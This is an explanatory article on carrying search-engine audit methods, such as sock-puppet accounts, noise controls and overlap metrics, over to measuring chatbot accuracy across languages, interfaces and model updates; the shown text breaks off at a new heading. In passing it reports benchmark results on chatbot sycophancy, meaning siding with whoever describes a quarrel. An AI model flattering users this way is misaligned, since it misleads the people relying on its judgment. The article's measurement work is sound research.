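# Using search-engine audit methods to measure chatbot accuracy across languages and over time

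## What is a search-engine audit, and what changes when the system writes its own answer?

A search-engine audit is a systematic test of a search engine by people who do not run it. They choose queries (the words a user types in) in advance, send them to the engine, record the results, and compare them between users, places, languages or dates. Researchers have run these audits since the early 2010s, often to look for discrimination or political slant. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many of the questions they used to type into a search engine. The same methods can measure how often a chatbot gets the facts right, whether it is as accurate in Polish as in English, and whether an update has changed either. But the methods need some changes, because a chatbot writes its own answer instead of returning a list of pages.

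The audit method comes from social science rather than accounting. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to detect racial discrimination by landlords. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes an experiment from that period in which pairs of testers posed as couples, gave the same backstory and visited twenty-five apartment houses with flats to rent. About 80% of the white pairs were told that a flat was available, against fewer than half of the pairs from an ethnic minority. The evidence of discrimination is the difference between these rates, since a single refusal could mean that the flat had already been let.

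Audits of software grew out of audits of landlords. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output in order to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The paper recounts how, in 2012, the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement hinting at an arrest record that she did not have. She then collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 real names, and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name sounded Black. An audit like this needs no cooperation from the system's owner, and it leads to a conclusion about the system as a whole, whereas engineers' test suites usually pass or fail one case at a time.

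Outsiders test outputs because they can seldom see anything else. One exception was SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents across the US used. American arranged the display so that its own flights came up first, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to give their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Internet companies today guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would settle much anyway, since what a program does depends on the data it runs on. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. A chatbot is even harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will give the right date for a treaty.

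### Five designs, and the parts of a working audit

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit an internet platform:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the program itself and study it. Publishing the code for that purpose also helps spammers who want to game it.
- A noninvasive user audit relies on ordinary users, who answer questions about what they did and saw online or share their search records. It leaves the platform undisturbed, but memories are poor, and without an experiment it is hard to say what caused a difference.
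- For a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to the platform and saves the responses, without imitating any particular user.
- A sock puppet audit uses simulated users, or sock puppets. Researchers set the traits of each one, such as its location or search history, so that they can measure the effect of a trait on the output.
- A crowdsourced audit works the same way with people in place of programs, either paid or volunteers.

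In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising audit method, partly because US anti-hacking law seemed to forbid a program from doing what a hired person could do freely. The legal restrictions have since eased a little. In March 2020, in a case Sandvig had brought, a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But Urman, Smirnov and Lasser point out that companies can still ban automated access in their terms of service and threaten to sue.

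Scraping and sock-puppet audits have also become harder to tell apart. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that researchers increasingly need browser automation even for scraping. They therefore sorted studies by whether the researchers had modelled a user with particular characteristics, regardless of the software they used.

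An audit of the sock puppet kind needs simulated users, a set of queries and, if it is to measure change, re-runs. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, describe how the parts fit together. Their sock puppets are ordinary Firefox and Chrome browsers on cloud machines. An extension wipes the cookies and other stored history, opens one of eight search engines and enters the first query on the exact minute. It then scrolls and clicks through the text, news, image and video results, aiming for fifty of each, while a second extension sends every page to a server. After another wipe the browser moves on to the next query and the next engine, with a new start every seven minutes. Because all the browsers start together, the time of day cannot explain a difference between them. The researchers vary the query, language, engine, browser and location, and try to hold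 everything else still. (Telling a real difference from a chance one takes a control account as well, an identical twin that sends the same query at the same moment.)

The query set limits what an audit can find, because a sock puppet collects only the answers to the queries researchers chose. A re-run repeats the collection later with the same protocol. Re-runs matter because platforms often change their algorithms without announcing it and, as Metaxa and colleagues note, leave no record of what users saw. If researchers did not collect results in March, they cannot recover them in June.

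### One question, two routes

Suppose a first-time voter asks, in German, from what age one may vote in the national election.

With a search engine, most of the work is over before the voter types anything. Google, in its guide for website owners, divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers, which are automated programs, have already followed links across the web and downloaded the pages they found. Google has analysed those pages, grouped near-duplicates, picked a representative of each group and stored information about it in the index, a very large database. That information includes the language of the page and the country it concerns. When the query arrives, Google's machines look up matching pages and rank them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops brings different results in Paris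 and in Hong Kong, to take Google's own example. Our voter would probably see Austrian pages in Vienna and German pages in Berlin. Either way the result is a list of links to pages that already existed, and an auditor can open each of them. (Google now also puts a machine-written summary above some lists. For an auditor, that summary belongs with the chatbots.)

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the user does not see, before the voter's question, which is called the prompt. Earlier conversation and account settings may add more text.

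The chatbot may also search the web or another store of documents and add what it finds to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, does not always happen. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search tools cite, refers to earlier findings that such tools often answer from the model's internal knowledge without a live search. A cited link is a rough sign that retrieval took place. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) put questions to ChatGPT's website with web search enabled, and found that 47% of the answers on one set of questions and 61% on another cited at least one source.

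The model then builds the answer one word at a time. It gives every candidate for the next word a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random, and the process starts again with that word added. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidate. If word *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

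*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Suppose an answer so far reads "you may vote from the age of", and only two continuations are possible, with "16" scoring two points higher than "18". At a temperature of 1, the system picks "16" 88% of the time and "18" 12% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of "16" to 98%, and raising it to 2 cuts the share to 73%. Near zero, the system picks the higher-scoring word almost every time. Each word also changes the scores of the words that follow. If the answer happens to open with "In Germany", "18" becomes almost certain, which is right for a voter in Berlin but wrong for one in Vienna.

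A voter uses the chatbot through its interface, meaning the website or app. Developers can also buy access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and receive raw text. API requests normally don't include the company's consumer system prompt or web search, but developers can add their own instructions and turn search on. They may also be able to set the temperature.

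Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, count nine layers between prompt and answer, including account routing, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the model version and the formatting of the finished text. Auditors can hold some of these fixed, such as the subscription and the visible settings, but they cannot check exactly which version of the model produced an answer. When Wang and colleagues sent identical test questions to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower through the interface. Ulloa and colleagues mention a similar problem in search audits, where APIs sometimes return different results from the web page. API tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but anyone who wants to measure what the public gets has to use the interface or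 show that the difference does not affect their findings.

### What there is to judge

A search-engine auditor records which existing pages the engine shows and in what order. Software can compare two such lists by counting the links they share and checking their positions. Some audits, such as those of personalisation, can be done without checking whether what the pages say is true. An auditor who does check can usually still read the pages, which were written by somebody other than the search company.

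A chatbot audit has to judge a new text, which may appear nowhere else and may come out differently on the next run. A run is one submission of one prompt in a fresh conversation, together with its answer. Encarnación and colleagues sent ChatGPT 401 multiple-choice questions, three times each under every condition they tested. With search off, two answers from the website to the same question shared, on average, only 40 to 48% of the distinct words used in either answer. Much of that difference is harmless rewording, but in the least stable condition the three runs also did not agree on an option for 21% of the questions in one set. The questions came from tests of social bias and safety, so the figures may not hold for plain facts. They still show that one answer is a sample of what the chatbot might have written, even on multiple-choice questions.

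Counting shared links doesn't help when the system writes its own answer. A person or program has to read each answer and decide whether the claim that matters is correct. For example, a fluent paragraph can give the right voting age but the wrong year for the law that set it. The auditor must also save the text immediately, because there may be no public page to go back to.

The standard for that decision is factual accuracy, which here means agreement with a reference answer. The auditors decide in advance which answer is correct for a given question, language, date and user. For the voting question, the reference answer is 16 for a user in Austria and 18 for one in Germany, though both may type the same German sentence. The date matters because Austria lowered its voting age from 18 to 16 in 2007, so a chatbot that relies on an older text will give an outdated answer. Language matters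 because the same question, translated into Polish and sent without a location, suggests that the user is asking about Poland.

An accuracy score is then the share of answers that match their reference answers, and the auditor has to specify which answers count in the total. Encarnación and colleagues exclude refusals and report them separately. If 70 of 100 answers are right, 10 are wrong and 20 are refusals, accuracy is 87.5% with refusals excluded and 70% with them included. A chatbot that refuses more often in one language than in another can look equally accurate in both when refusals are excluded, but much less accurate in the first when they are included.

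Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak found that audit research relies heavily on English-language data and Western countries, above all the US, and they argue that its findings need not hold elsewhere. Even where a platform runs the same algorithm everywhere, the pages available to it differ by language, and so do the results. These differences can affect a chatbot with web search twice, through the text it was trained on and through the pages it retrieves.

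## How do sock puppets separate a search engine's behaviour from chance?

Two people who type the same words into Google at the same moment may get different results, even if nothing else about them differs. So an auditor who sets up a male and a female sock puppet and sees different results can't yet conclude that gender affected them. Auditors usually get around this problem by running one of the puppets twice. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, developed this method on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in late 2012 and early 2013, and later auditors have borrowed heavily from it.

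### Noise, and how to control it

Several things can change the results of a query regardless of who sent it. Search companies update their indexes all the time, and they run many data centres, whose copies of the index don't always match. They infer a user's rough location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They also run A/B tests, in which they show some users an altered page to see whether they click more.

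A search can also affect the one after it. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google from a Boston connection for "hawaii" and then immediately for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", they got the Boston shop and shops in Hawaii. To find out how long this effect, which they call carry-over, lasts, they ran two browsers side by side. One searched for a first term, waited, and then searched for a second term, while the other searched only for the second. With "test" followed by "touring", Google mixed in pages about Turing tests, and the two browsers shared only seven of ten results on average if the wait was under ten minutes. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Bing and DuckDuckGo had no carry-over.

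The researchers designed the experiment to avoid most of these problems. All accounts sent the same query at the same time, so an index update would affect them all alike, and then waited 11 minutes before the next query. The researchers fixed the network routing so that every query for a given engine went to the same address, which ruled out differences between data centres. All accounts used IP addresses from one small block, unless location was the trait under test.

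No outsider can switch off a company's A/B tests, however. For that reason each experiment had one more account than it had traits to compare. To test the three genders that Google offered at sign-up, the researchers created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female. The two female accounts had the same settings and the same history, and sent the same queries at the same moment. Any difference between their results was noise, and its size is the noise floor. A trait gets the credit only for differences above that floor:

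effect of the trait = (share of results common to the two controls) − (share common to the treated account and its control)

The treated account is the one with the changed trait. If two controls share 92% of their results, and the treated account shares 85% with its control, the trait explains 7 percentage points of the difference. Without a second control, an auditor would report a difference of 15 points, more than half of it noise. With 120 queries and ten results for each, the treated account has 180 results that its control lacks. The trait explains about 84 of them, but the auditor can't tell which ones from the subtraction. The subtraction also works only if the noise is equally strong in both comparisons, which is another reason to run all the accounts together.

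### Measuring overlap and order

"Share of results" needs an exact definition. Hannák and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of links that two lists have in common, divided by the number of different links in the two lists together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two pages of ten results share nine links, they contain eleven different links in total, so their Jaccard index is 9/11, or 0.82. Two pages with the same links score 1, even if the links appear in a different order.

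Auditors compare the order of results using Kendall's tau. Ten results form 45 pairs, and each pair is either in the same order on both pages or in the opposite order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by 45. If two neighbouring results swap places and nothing else changes, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96.

Chance lowers tau much more than it lowers the Jaccard index. In a week-long trial with identically configured Firefox browsers on Google, the Jaccard index averaged 0.998 but tau averaged only 0.88, which corresponds to about three of 45 pairs of links being in the opposite order. The browsers got almost exactly the same links, in a slightly different order. A small change in the links is therefore much easier to detect than a small change in their ranking.

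### Which traits mattered

Hannák and colleagues first measured how much personalisation real people were getting. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The users' browsers ran 80 searches through the researchers' server, which sent each query again from two fresh accounts with almost no history. Differences between the two fresh accounts' results showed how much results varied by chance (the noise floor). Personalisation changed a further 11.7% of the real users' results on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

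Personalisation varied widely around the average. Results near the top of the page differed less than those further down. On Google, company names and political terms were among the most personalised queries, while factual queries such as "what is gout" and "what is lupus" were among the least.

Researchers can't tell from real accounts which trait causes a difference in search results, because they don't have all the information that Google or Bing has about the accounts' owners. So Hannák and colleagues created new accounts and changed one trait at a time. In most of these experiments, every account ran the same 120 queries daily for 30 days.

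| Trait | What the researchers compared | Effect on Google | Effect on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Logged in, logged out, no cookies | Different order | Different links and order |
| Location of the IP address | Ten US states | Different links and order | Different links and order |
| Browser and operating system | Five browsers, four systems | None above noise | None above noise |
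| Gender and age in the profile | Three genders, six ages | None above noise | None above noise |
| Past searches and clicks | Accounts imitating 20 demographic groups | None above noise | None above noise |
| Browsing on other websites | Accounts imitating 20 demographic groups | None above noise | Not tested |

The observed effects were modest. Between states, the average Jaccard index was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. On Google, that is roughly one replaced result for every two pages of ten results. Compared with a user who had no cookies, a user logged in to Google saw the same links, but with the order changed in about two places per page. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalise, returned practically the same results wherever the query came from.

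The lack of any effect from a user's history surprised the researchers, who tried a cruder test. They gave each of ten accounts a news website of its own, such as Fox News. The account ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked on its own site whenever that site came up. After 30 days, neither Google nor Bing ranked the sites any higher for the accounts that kept clicking on them. (Ulloa and colleagues, in a summary of this work, list browsing history among the traits that mattered, but the experiments found no such effect.)

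The queries had to be simultaneous. When Hannák and colleagues compared an account's results with those from the day before, the average Jaccard index was about 0.9, so waiting a day changed the links about as much as moving to another state did. An auditor who tested Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday could not have told the two effects apart.

A search engine may also detect a sock puppet's trait, such as its location, incorrectly. Nine of the 22 machines that Hannák and colleagues rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received British results, probably because a database that matches IP addresses to places contained a wrong entry. The researchers stopped using Amazon's machines for these experiments. An audit that uses rented machines to compare countries should check for this problem before collecting data.

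Hannák and colleagues caution that a test of this kind can find personalisation but can't prove that there is none, because some untested trait or query might still trigger it. Their queries were in English and on topics of interest to Americans, and the search companies have had more than a decade since the study to change their systems.

### Hundreds of agents at a time

Hannák and colleagues ran all their browsers on a single machine. To study what happens at a much larger scale, Ulloa and colleagues made 15 collections between February 2020 and May 2021. Each used 20 to 720 sock puppets, which they call agents, on rented cloud machines in up to six regions of the world. Most collections covered Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu, and one added the Chinese engines Sogou and So.

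These agents imitate an anonymous user and never log in. The wipe between queries guards against carry-over. Later versions of the software also guard against it by rotating engines, so an agent with six engines on its list returns to the same one only after 42 minutes. With rotation, each engine receives fewer requests from any one address and is less likely to show a captcha (a test meant to tell people from programs). Rotation also spreads the data loss across all the engines if a machine breaks down.

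Ulloa and colleagues judge the collections by coverage, the share of the agents assigned to a condition that brought back at least one page of results. It was usually above 80% and often nearly complete, but some of the gaps were very large:

- Google recognised the agents as programs more often in Chrome than in Firefox. In October 2020, coverage of its text results was 99% in Firefox and 30% in Chrome.
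- Yandex tolerated few requests from the same address before it blocked text and news searches. The researchers eventually settled for its first page of results.
- With 720 agents, the researchers' own server could not take in the pages fast enough. Chrome's coverage on Google fell from 96% for text results to 15% for images, which the agents collected later in the routine.
- A collection about the 2020 US election ran for more than four days with only one machine for each combination of region, engine and browser. If a machine failed early, nearly all the data for its combination went missing, and Firefox's coverage on Baidu ended up at 3%.

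Gaps like these can bias a comparison as well as reduce the data available for it. If Google blocks Chrome agents halfway through a list of queries, the Chrome results cover only the first half of the list, while the Firefox results cover all of it. An apparent difference between the browsers may then be due to the different queries.

Sometimes the engine also processed a different query from the one entered. One engine changed the Spanish word "protesta" to "protestant" because of the agent's location, and Baidu garbled the accented letters in the Portuguese "manifestação". Anyone auditing several languages should therefore check which query the engine processed.

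Most of Ulloa and colleagues' advice is about keeping the agents alike and the data complete. Search companies redesign their pages without notice, so researchers have to test their software before every collection. They should save the whole page and extract the results afterwards, because a program that saves only selected parts may miss results after a redesign. Agents also need checkpoints to resume from after a network failure and a way to handle cookie notices, which differ by region. Ulloa and colleagues added 24 spare machines for São Paulo because that region had been unreliable.

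### Is one control account enough?

Researchers can study random variation in search results by running many identical agents. In *The Matter of Chance* (2021), Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa ran 200 identical agents on six search engines with the queries "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders". The agents had no history that an engine could use for personalisation, but their results still varied within every engine. The researchers doubt that a single control account is enough to capture this variation.

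In the worked example, the two controls that share 92% of their results give only one estimate of the noise floor. If other pairs of identical accounts share anything from 84% to 97%, the treated account's 85% is within the range of chance, and the 7-point difference may have nothing to do with the trait. With *n* identical accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 accounts give 190 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each account appears in 19 of them, but together they show how much the noise varies.

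Hannák and colleagues had only one control per experiment, but they compared it with its twin on 120 queries a day, usually for a month. Noise that changes from one query to the next largely averages out over that many comparisons. The effect of an A/B test that put one twin in a different group for the whole month would not average out, and researchers would need more controls to detect it.

In *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) collected results for coronavirus queries in three languages from six engines and found that each engine's ranking of sources was partly random. So early in the pandemic, people who entered the same query in the same engine could get different sources by chance.

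### A check with real users

A scripted account with a month of history is a poor substitute for someone who has used Google for ten years. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, therefore went back to real people. In the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they recruited 187 participants in the US, who installed a browser extension. The extension ran the same searches simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window, which doesn't use the person's existing cookies. It searched for 21 political queries and the four searches that Google suggested for each, and collected 15,337 pairs of result pages.

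Both pages in a pair came from the same computer at the same moment, so neither location nor time could explain a difference between them. What remained was the effect of the participant's cookies and account. To measure it, Robertson and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list. At each depth *d*, it takes the share of links that the first *d* results of the two lists have in common, and then adds these shares up with shrinking weights:

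RBO(*S*, *T*, *p*) = (1 − *p*) Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*<sup>d−1</sup> × |*S*<sub>1:d</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>1:d</sub>| / *d*

Personalisation is then 1 − RBO. It was relatively low, and 19.3% higher for people who were logged in to Google than for those who were not. Hannák and colleagues had also found that logging in mattered, so the results from real users confirm those from simulated users on this point. Personalisation did not differ overall between supporters of the two parties. *The Matter of Chance* adds that *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which also had 187 participants, found no filter bubbles, meaning results that keep users within the views they already hold.

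Real users who regularly used Google Docs, Drive or Maps tended to get more personalised results, whether or not they were logged in. None of the scripted accounts had years of documents and journeys, so the earlier experiments could hardly have detected this.

However, the extension opened only one incognito window, so there was no identical pair of windows to measure how much results vary by chance. Some of the measured personalisation must be noise, so the overall level is probably too high. The comparison between logged-in and logged-out users still holds if the noise was about the same for both groups.

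### Adding traits one after another

Hannák and colleagues changed one trait and kept everything else fixed. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) instead added traits in steps. In the spring of 2024 they had programs run queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, along with general queries such as "how to tie a tie" for comparison. At first the programs differed only in location (Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York). Next, the researchers set each browser to the main language of its location. Finally, they had each program visit 20 local news pages before searching, to give it cookies and a short browsing history. Programs with the same profile served as controls.

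Results tended to differ more between locations than within them, and the gap was wider for queries about the conflict than for general ones. Setting the browser language widened the gap further, especially on Google. Damião and colleagues conclude that browsing history also affects results, but the increase it produced was statistically significant only for Google. Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect on Google a decade earlier. Google may have changed since, or the effect may be specific to news about a war.

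The stepwise design makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single trait. In the second step, a program in Brazil differed from one in New York in both location and browser language, so either or both could explain a difference in their results. The researchers also didn't translate most of their queries, so the audit can't show how results change when people ask in another language.

The Israel-Palestine audit's numbers are also difficult to compare with those of Robertson and colleagues. Both audits used 1 − RBO, but Damião and colleagues set the parameter *p* to 0.7 in the Israel-Palestine audit, while Robertson and colleagues set it to 0.938. A lower *p* gives more weight to the top of the list. If two lists differ only in the order of their top two results, 1 − RBO is 0.30 with the first setting and 0.06 with the second.

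### What people search for, click and believe

Sock puppets send queries that researchers wrote, so they can't show what people really search for. In *WebSearcher*, a paper about a tool for collecting search results automatically, Robertson and Wilson (2020) acknowledge that the method doesn't capture any particular person's experience. They also see an advantage in this, because researchers can publish the data without exposing anyone's private searches.

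Sock puppets also scroll and click only as scripted. Ulloa and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows whether more natural behaviour, such as resting the mouse on a result, would change what the search engine shows next. How much a difference in results matters also depends on clicks. Robertson and colleagues cite research in which the top three results received more than half of all clicks, so a changed link in eighth place may affect almost nobody. Their own audit used real people's browsers, but a browser extension did the searching, and the audit didn't record what participants would have clicked or whether the results influenced their decisions.

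A difference in links may not be a difference in information, since two websites can carry the same facts. Damião and colleagues tested this by sorting the websites into broad categories such as news and health. On Google and DuckDuckGo, programs with different profiles still received a different mix of categories, but on Yahoo most of the difference disappeared. None of these measures accounts for whether the pages are true, so two control accounts that receive the same ten false pages have a Jaccard index of 1.

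## Can a simulated user stand in for a real chatbot user?

In the search experiments of 2012 and 2013, giving a sock puppet a month of scripted searches and clicks did not change its Google or Bing results by more than chance, so a blank browser was good enough for many purposes. Auditors of chatbots often start from blank accounts too, but they have less reason to rely on them, because a chatbot's input can include things the user wrote weeks ago, and the model writes its answer from the whole input.

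### What goes into an answer besides the question

Suppose the first-time voter who asked about the voting age in German had told the chatbot in spring that she was moving to Vienna. The chatbot may have saved this as a memory, a note about the user that the company stores and can add to later conversations. With "lives in Vienna" in the input, the answer is more likely to be 16. She may also have written custom instructions, which are standing requests in the account's settings. "Always answer in one sentence" could make the chatbot leave out the explanation of the difference between Austria and Germany. If she had asked about the Bundestag two messages earlier, that text would probably still be in the input and would make an answer about Germany more likely. Earlier turns can affect a chatbot for as long as the conversation lasts, whereas the effect of an earlier search on Google disappeared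 after ten minutes.

Her subscription matters as well, because it determines which models she can use. Even then, the model name on the screen doesn't settle which model answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may route accounts, sessions or single requests to different variants of a model without saying so, for example during an A/B test. Google's Gemini can also draw on a person's search history, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) note in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. (Angelina Wang led that study. Jennifer Wang led the 2026 comparison of APIs and interfaces.)

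Most of the big commercial chatbots have memory switched on by default, and deleting the memories may not clear an account completely. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with long lists of personal details. A program then held conversations in their names with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and the researchers tested which details the chatbots could bring up later. The memories that users can inspect contained about 20% fewer details than the chatbots had stored. All five chatbots still revealed some details after the researchers deleted everything they could. The study was about privacy and did not test whether leftover memories change factual answers, but an auditor who needs a blank account is safer opening a new one with memory off than clearing an old one.

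### A controlled measurement of a rare user

If a new account with memory off and no custom instructions gets a wrong answer, the user's earlier conversations can't be the cause. Two such accounts can serve as controls for each other, and another team can set up the same kind of account later.

But the result describes a user with no history, and because memory is usually on by default, few regular users are likely to fit that description. What the public as a whole gets is a weighted average:

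*A* = Σ<sub>g</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>* × *a<sub>g</sub>*

Here *w<sub>g</sub>* is the share of questions that come from users of type *g*, and *a<sub>g</sub>* is the chatbot's accuracy for those users. Suppose clean accounts send 5% of all questions and the chatbot answers 90% of them correctly, compared with 84% for everyone else. Its accuracy for the public as a whole is then 84.3%, but an audit that uses only clean accounts would measure 90%. Outsiders know neither the shares nor the accuracy for most groups, so they can't correct the figure.

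Using only clean accounts can also distort comparisons between languages. Suppose clean accounts get 90% right answers in German and 80% in Polish, a gap of ten points. Other users will have the same gap only if their memories and instructions change accuracy by the same amount in both languages. If those users get 84% in German and 70% in Polish, their gap is 14 points and the audit has understated it. An auditor can check for this by giving a second set of accounts some history and asking them a sample of the same questions.

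### The same questions through the interface and the API

Wang and colleagues used clean accounts to measure how the interface affects a score without personalisation. Between March and May 2026 they tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, and matched each one to the API model with the closest documented name. The accounts were new, with memory and chat history off, and all accounts for a given company had the same subscription.

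Every question went through both routes five times. Each trial started from a fresh browser profile with no cookies or stored history, and the trials rotated among the accounts. To prevent a model update from falling between the two halves of a comparison, the researchers' software waited until every session, including those on the API, had the right model selected and the prompt ready. It then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, much as Hannák and colleagues had synchronised their searches.

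The researchers turned web search off for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so every Gemini prompt, on both routes, included an instruction not to search. The scores therefore don't measure how accurate the chatbots are when they can search the web, as they can for many real users.

The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school science, arithmetic and common sense, and Wang and colleagues used a subset of 858 questions from these. Two others measure social bias and sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever is describing a quarrel. The ninth, AA-Omniscience, is the closest to an audit of factual accuracy. They used 200 of its expert-level questions, which cover fields such as law, health, finance and software and which the chatbot answers in its own words. A language model graded the answers against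 the reference answers, and questions that a chatbot declined to answer did not count.

Across the nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 5.6 points). All seven systems had lower average scores through the interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Results for individual systems on single benchmarks varied far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower through the interface on the sycophancy test, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 2.5 points higher through the interface on social bias.

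On the factual questions, average accuracy was 49.9% through the API and 46.0% through the interface:

| System | API | Interface | API with a copied system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 50.4% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 58.0% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.1% | 11.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
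| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 63.1% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 63.2% | 61.5% | Not tested |

The loss ranges from 1.7 points, which could be chance, to almost ten, so an auditor who has only an API score can't subtract four points to get the score that the public would see. The two Gemini settings, for example, have nearly equal scores through the API but differ by eight points on the website.

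API testing ranked the systems almost correctly on these questions, with only GPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash Fast changing places. The systems' scores ranged so widely, from 12% to over 60%, that a difference of a few points seldom changed the order. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge on which all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the two rankings had almost nothing in common (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order). An API test may therefore be good enough to show which of two very unequal chatbots is more accurate, but not to rank two that score similarly well.

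Answers were also less stable through the interface. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same prompt are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface. An auditor who uses an API pilot to decide how many runs are needed will therefore tend to choose too few. Agreement on the factual questions was lower, averaging about 86% across the seven systems through the interface. Claude Haiku had the highest agreement on these questions, 94%, but mainly because it was consistently wrong.

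Wang and colleagues also compared the effect of switching between the API and the interface with the effect of a new model. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, and the older model sometimes scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking's scores differed by an average of 5.0 points between the API and the interface. An auditor who collected the first round of answers through the API and the second through the interface could easily mistake the effect of that switch for a model update.

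### Can API settings reproduce the interface?

Making the API behave like the website would be very useful, and the obvious thing to try is adding the website's system prompt. Copies of these prompts circulate publicly, though they may be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues added them to the API requests for five of the systems.

The copied prompts lowered the API's test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%. But the average absolute gap in accuracy between the API and the interface barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4 across all the benchmarks.

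The factual scores in the table above all changed with the copied prompt, but the average gap between these five systems and their interfaces barely did, going from 4.7 points to 4.6. The prompt brought Gemini 3 Flash Fast within about two points of its interface, pushed both ChatGPT models below theirs, and moved both Claude models further from theirs. Someone who had tested only Gemini might have concluded that the method works.

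The researchers also varied the temperature, a related sampling setting and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. They tested four models on two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on everyday common sense. The sampling settings never changed accuracy significantly, and the amount of reasoning did so in one of the eight model-benchmark combinations. Neither benchmark tests factual recall, so these settings could still affect accuracy on factual questions. But there is no known way to configure an API so that it can substitute for the interface.

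### Which model was behind the website?

The main weakness of the comparison is that Wang and colleagues could match models only by name. A company might serve different variants of a model under the same name on its website and through its API, in which case some of the 3.4-point gap would come from the models rather than the interface. This hardly matters for an audit of what the public gets, since users receive the less accurate answers whatever the cause, but it matters a great deal for explaining or fixing the gap.

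The researchers tested for uneven routing by asking the same 200 social-bias questions from three accounts per company. Scores varied by little more than a point at most among the Claude accounts and among the Gemini accounts. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). These results are weak evidence against uneven routing, because a test with three accounts could easily miss a variant that the company shows to one user in twenty.

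The ChatGPT accounts were Enterprise accounts, which are sold to organisations. People on the free version may get different models and instructions, so the size of the gap for them is unknown. The paper's main text also says that every question was asked in a new chat, but an appendix describes the social-bias questions as following one another in a single session. A check with separate chats gave nearly the same scores for the two systems tested (83.1% instead of 84.0%, and 93.7% instead of 93.9%), so this discrepancy probably has little effect on the results.

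### Eight hundred real users

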